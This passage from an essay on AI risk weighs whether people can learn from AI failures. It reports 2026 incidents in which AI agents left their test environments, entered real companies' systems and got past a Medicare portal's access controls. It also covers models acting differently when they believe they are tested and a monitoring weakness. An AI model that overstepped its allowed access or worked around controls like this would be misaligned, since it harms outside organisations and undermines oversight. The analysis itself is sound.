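Developers would therefore have to succeed on the first attempt, using methods they had been able to test only on weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach afterwards. NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators thought the fuel system had probably leaked during the eleven-month journey. The system was based on one designed for Earth satellites, which use it much sooner after launch. NASA learned from the loss and sent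 another probe three years later, but in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, nobody would survive a failure with superintelligence to try again.

Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some physicists wondered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They couldn't test this on a small scale, so they did the calculations and correctly concluded that it would not happen. In 1954, however, an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had overlooked a reaction in the fuel. A good theory can sometimes let people succeed without testing first, but even a good theory can leave something out. No current theory of how trained AI systems acquire goals is nearly as reliable as nuclear physics.

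The most common reply is that weaker systems will give people warnings and practice. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, accepted in 2022 that developers have to succeed on the first attempt that could be fatal, but argued that they can learn useful things from earlier attempts. Capabilities usually grow gradually, so the last system that people can control may be quite similar to the first one that they can't. Developers can also use controllable systems to study, monitor and test their successors.

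Suppose a training method leaves 100 kinds of fault, of which 95 appear in weaker systems and five appear only in a system that could defeat people. Practice on weaker systems might remove all 95. The disagreement is about whether the other five have the same causes. If they do, the same repairs may remove them too, but if they don't, another ten years of practice on weaker systems won't help.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the second outcome, because they think nobody can test an AI in advance under the conditions that matter. A general who obeys the law while other units could easily stop him has not shown what he would do if they couldn't. His government couldn't find out by pretending to give him the whole army, because he would probably notice. Current models lend this view some support, since they already behave differently when they believe they are being tested, and newer ones show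 more signs of noticing.

Still, the general's behavior under ordinary conditions, whether loyal or disloyal, is some evidence about him. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no prospect of defeating humanity, but they misbehaved anyway. Such warnings are useful if people act on them, although a system patient enough to wait would give none. The argument is also stronger if one system becomes far more capable than all others. If many systems have similar capabilities, the failure of one might leave people with others that still worked, unless they all had the same fault or cooperated.

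The argument shows that theories based on learning from accidents apply only up to the first failure that nobody can recover from. It does not show that AI is unique, because an all-out nuclear war might not allow a second attempt either, and Bostrom's black ball could be a pathogen.

### Power without loss of control

Michael Nielsen's *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) takes a position between those who fear a rogue superintelligence and those who regard AI as an ordinary technology. Nielsen thinks a superintelligence might well escape control, but that how much power it gives itself or its users matters more. A dictator or a doomsday cult could do enormous damage with a perfectly obedient system. Casper made a similar point using the example of nuclear weapons, but he was mainly concerned with reckless governments and companies, while Nielsen is also concerned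 with what science might make available to anyone.

As science advances, it gives individuals and small groups more power to help and to harm. Nielsen asks whether it will produce a "recipe for ruin", which he defines as a simple, cheap set of instructions that a few people with ordinary education and resources could follow to cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows of one today. He expects people to find one someday if research continues under present institutions, and much sooner with superintelligence. If superintelligence were not approaching, he would probably have left the problem to later generations.

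This is close to Bostrom's urn, but Nielsen focuses on how fast people draw from it. If science makes 20 major discoveries a year and one in 10,000 is a black ball, people would make 2,000 draws in a century and have about an 18% chance of drawing at least one black ball. If AI fits that century of discovery into ten years, the chance is still about 18%, but people have only ten years to prepare.

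Research on defences might speed up equally, in which case acceleration alone would change little. But manufacturing vaccines and negotiating treaties take time that faster research can't remove. Nielsen also stresses that the order of discoveries matters. A pathogen that devastates one population may not harm another that is already immune. He worries most about recipes that no defence could stop, where the only protection would be to avoid that branch of research.

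Nielsen admits that he cannot prove any of this, and proof is hard to give. If people can already describe a route to disaster in detail, finding it did not take superhuman intelligence. A convincing description might also lead people to block the route, or it might help someone follow it. These difficulties would exist even if the danger did not. By contrast, when Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs, they could name an element that might sustain a chain reaction. Nielsen suspects that physicists and chemists take recipes for ruin more seriously than economists do because their training gives them a sense of how much in nature is still undiscovered, which may explain the disagreement but doesn't show who is right.

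Nielsen's view implies that aligning AI would not remove the danger, but alignment would still reduce it. A developer could train a system to refuse to help with weapons, and governments can arrest people who misuse an obedient system but can't arrest a rogue one. Alignment would also help defenders use AI safely. People could still cause harm if they obtained a system without such refusals or controlled the developer.

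### One disaster or a gradual loss

Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with a single decisive event. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts such decisive risks with accumulative ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it can't recover from a shock. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, define an existential risk as one from which humanity could never recover its full potential, so by definition humanity couldn't learn from such a failure and try again. A permanent loss of control over the future would count, even if everyone survived.

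Such a loss need not begin with a disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a sequence in which people hand important decisions to AI systems, gradually lose real influence, and finally have no realistic way to regain it. They add that handing over decisions is not enough to cause this loss. A city that lets AI run its water supply can still reverse that decision if it keeps engineers who understand the pipes and a council that can cancel the contract.

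People can sometimes correct slow damage in time. Chemists warned in 1974 that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to limit the gases in 1987. Scientists could measure ozone levels, and manufacturers had substitutes for the gases. No comparable measurement exists for the loss of human influence. The nearest equivalents are narrow measures such as the share of code changes that any person reviews, which fell at the firm that He and colleagues studied. Such a decline includes no obvious accident that would prompt people to stop it.

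The older theories fit this kind of damage much better than they fit a decisive disaster, because Collingridge and Tainter both dealt with commitments that build up gradually and become hard to undo. Nielsen's recipe for ruin belongs partly to both categories, because the power available to small groups would build up slowly through many useful discoveries before somebody used it once.

### Agents outside their tests

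Failures so far have been much smaller. After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic found three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. Hamit's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that these cases involved only six runs, which is about one in 23,500.

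The models were doing exercises in which they had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional network. Anthropic told them they had no internet access, but its testing partner's machines were connected.

| Model | What it did | What it made of the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials from a real company and opened a database with several hundred rows of live data | Judged the company probably real and continued, in some runs deciding it must be part of the exercise |
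| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, then used a security company's credentials to go further | Acted as if everything belonged to the exercise |
| Internal research model | Entered one company's online application | Concluded that the system was real and unconnected to the exercise, and stopped |

Perrow distinguished normal accidents from component failures, in which a part breaks and causes trouble that designers could have foreseen. Parts of the Anthropic cases look like normal accidents. In the Opus 4.7 case, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real company. Anthropic and its partner had misunderstood each other about the machine's network connection, and the model's instructions contained false information. Neither the shared name nor the false information would have caused harm if the machine had been isolated. The false information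 misled the model much as the valve indicator misled operators at Three Mile Island.

But Perrow's theory also requires tight coupling, and there was less of it here. The earliest case dated from April and nobody noticed until July, so there was plenty of time to stop the tests. The damage did not spread uncontrollably from company to company, and the software library's own security systems removed the harmful program after about an hour. Daily Maverick's *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them. This is worrying because people can't use the extra time that loose coupling gives them if they don't know anything is wrong.

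The rest happened because of the agents' own choices. Anthropic called the cases closer to an "operational failure" than a failure of alignment. It found no evidence of a model "pursuing a goal of its own", according to Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations*. Anthropic's assessment seems fair for most of what happened, because the models were doing their assigned task under a false belief. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after judging that the company was probably real. Mythos 5 also met several obstacles before it could publish its software and kept looking for ways past them, which a faulty valve does not do.

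The research model received the same false instruction but stopped. The three exercises differed, so the comparison is imperfect, but it shows that the set-up did not make the full damage inevitable. Correct isolation would have prevented all three break-ins, and better judgement would have cut short at least one. Perrow's theory focuses on remedies like isolation and offers little on improving judgement, because he thought it was usually a mistake to blame operators.

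A case in Australia looks less like a normal accident. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got past controls on a website for statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and opened files that were not public. No patient records were found. A control that blocks access is a sign that the owner wants people to stay out, and an agent does not get past one because of a coincidence of names. The agent may have treated the restriction as an obstacle to its task rather than an instruction, but that would still be a fault in the agent.

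An AI security tool called ARTEX left a researcher's test environment and took data from the American software company WorkOS. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) reports that the data included customers' names, contact details and parts of their conversations with the company. The access began on 25 October, and an employee noticed it five days later. The researcher came forward, said it had been an accident and reported deleting the data. WorkOS had left several ordinary security weaknesses open, any of which an auditor might have found, so its side of the incident looks more like a component failure. Pauses at the big AI companies would not have prevented the incident.

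Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, listed similar incidents involving agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations. Because these organisations have different staff and models, Perrow would look for the cause in what they have in common. They all test how well agents can hack, which requires giving dangerous abilities to a system whose isolation may be faulty. But companies also began to look much harder for such incidents after July, so the number of reports may have risen faster than the number of incidents.

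### Whether people learned

The theory of learning through accidents predicts that people will investigate a failure, share what they find and change how they work. At first this happened quickly. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's announcement, just as an airline might check its own planes after a competitor's crash. It suspended its cybersecurity tests the day the search began and had identified all three cases by the next day.

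OpenAI learned less thoroughly. Two months after the disclosure, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* puts the length of the pause at 11 days. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some attempts succeeded, and OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents had used. It also reported a fault in a widely used data compression program so that other companies could protect themselves.

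Overhauling security is a good use of a pause in training, but outsiders have had to take some of the results on trust. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found a weakness that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI said it had repaired every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

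Public institutions took longer, and some of their rules were under way before the accidents happened.

| Response | When and how fast | What has happened since October |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic suspends cybersecurity tests | 23 July, the day it found suspicious runs | European officials have asked it for more details of its incidents |
| OpenAI pauses training | September, for 11 days | Training has resumed without internet access |
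| EU enforcement powers | 2 August 2026, more than five years after the Commission proposed the law | Officials have sent further questions about incidents |
| Illinois audit law | Passed by early June, law in July | Congress is debating how far to restrict state rules |
| White House accord | 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure | Companies have set their first deadlines |

According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. On 6 November, the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many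 incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe.

Virkkunen said the Commission had to question the companies because, although they had filed reports, her officials lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. The law's reach is also uncertain. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) and Punto Informatico report that some lawyers argue it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model gets out and affects the European market. A company whose model never left its test would therefore have little reason to report a near miss. A court may have to decide how far the law reaches.

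Illinois passed its law before anyone knew about the summer's break-ins. According to Edinger (2026), in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, the law requires independent auditors to examine the safety practices of leading AI developers every year. Legislators were therefore acting on foresight, which Collingridge considered unreliable. But he would probably have approved of regular audits, because they are a way to find faults early without having to predict a particular accident.

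The White House accord is faster and weaker. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document in which six companies promise internal controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and review by a board committee. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, although the Federal Trade Commission has separately opened an investigation into several AI companies. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor chosen and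 paid by the company it inspects is better than none, but the company can withhold findings it dislikes.

People can learn from others' accidents only if they know the cause. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) describes a count by the security company Manifold of 59 public incidents in which AI agents did harm that their operators had not intended. Companies took a median of 70 days to disclose the incidents. They fully explained the root cause in 24% of cases and named the exact model and version in 12%. Manifold sells protection against such incidents, so it has a financial interest in the subject. In aviation, by contrast, international rules call for a preliminary report on a serious accident within 30 days, and investigators normally name the type of aircraft at once.

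The number of American rules on AI may grow or shrink. CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* reports that the country still has no comprehensive federal law on AI. A bill in Congress would stop states from placing new obligations on developers for auditing, incident reporting and transparency about risk. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors now wants to let stricter state laws stand. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, called three years "a lifetime in AI" in objecting to a proposal that would restrict state laws for that long.

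He was exaggerating less than it might seem. If the length of task that agents can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about a thousandfold in three years. The response in 2026 was quick by the standard of earlier technologies. Congress took two years to create a new aviation agency after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, but aircraft did not change much in that time. On the current trend, the length of task that agents can complete would more than triple between OpenAI's disclosure and the date when company boards are due to review the accord.

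Sienicki and Sienicki call the difference between what AI systems can do and what people can control the capability-control gap. They point out that nobody can measure the two on a common scale, and that a widening gap is not necessarily dangerous if the safeguards started with a wide margin. The break-ins suggest that the margin for isolating agents was small. Companies and governments could still investigate and make repairs afterwards, and learning from accidents works best when they can.
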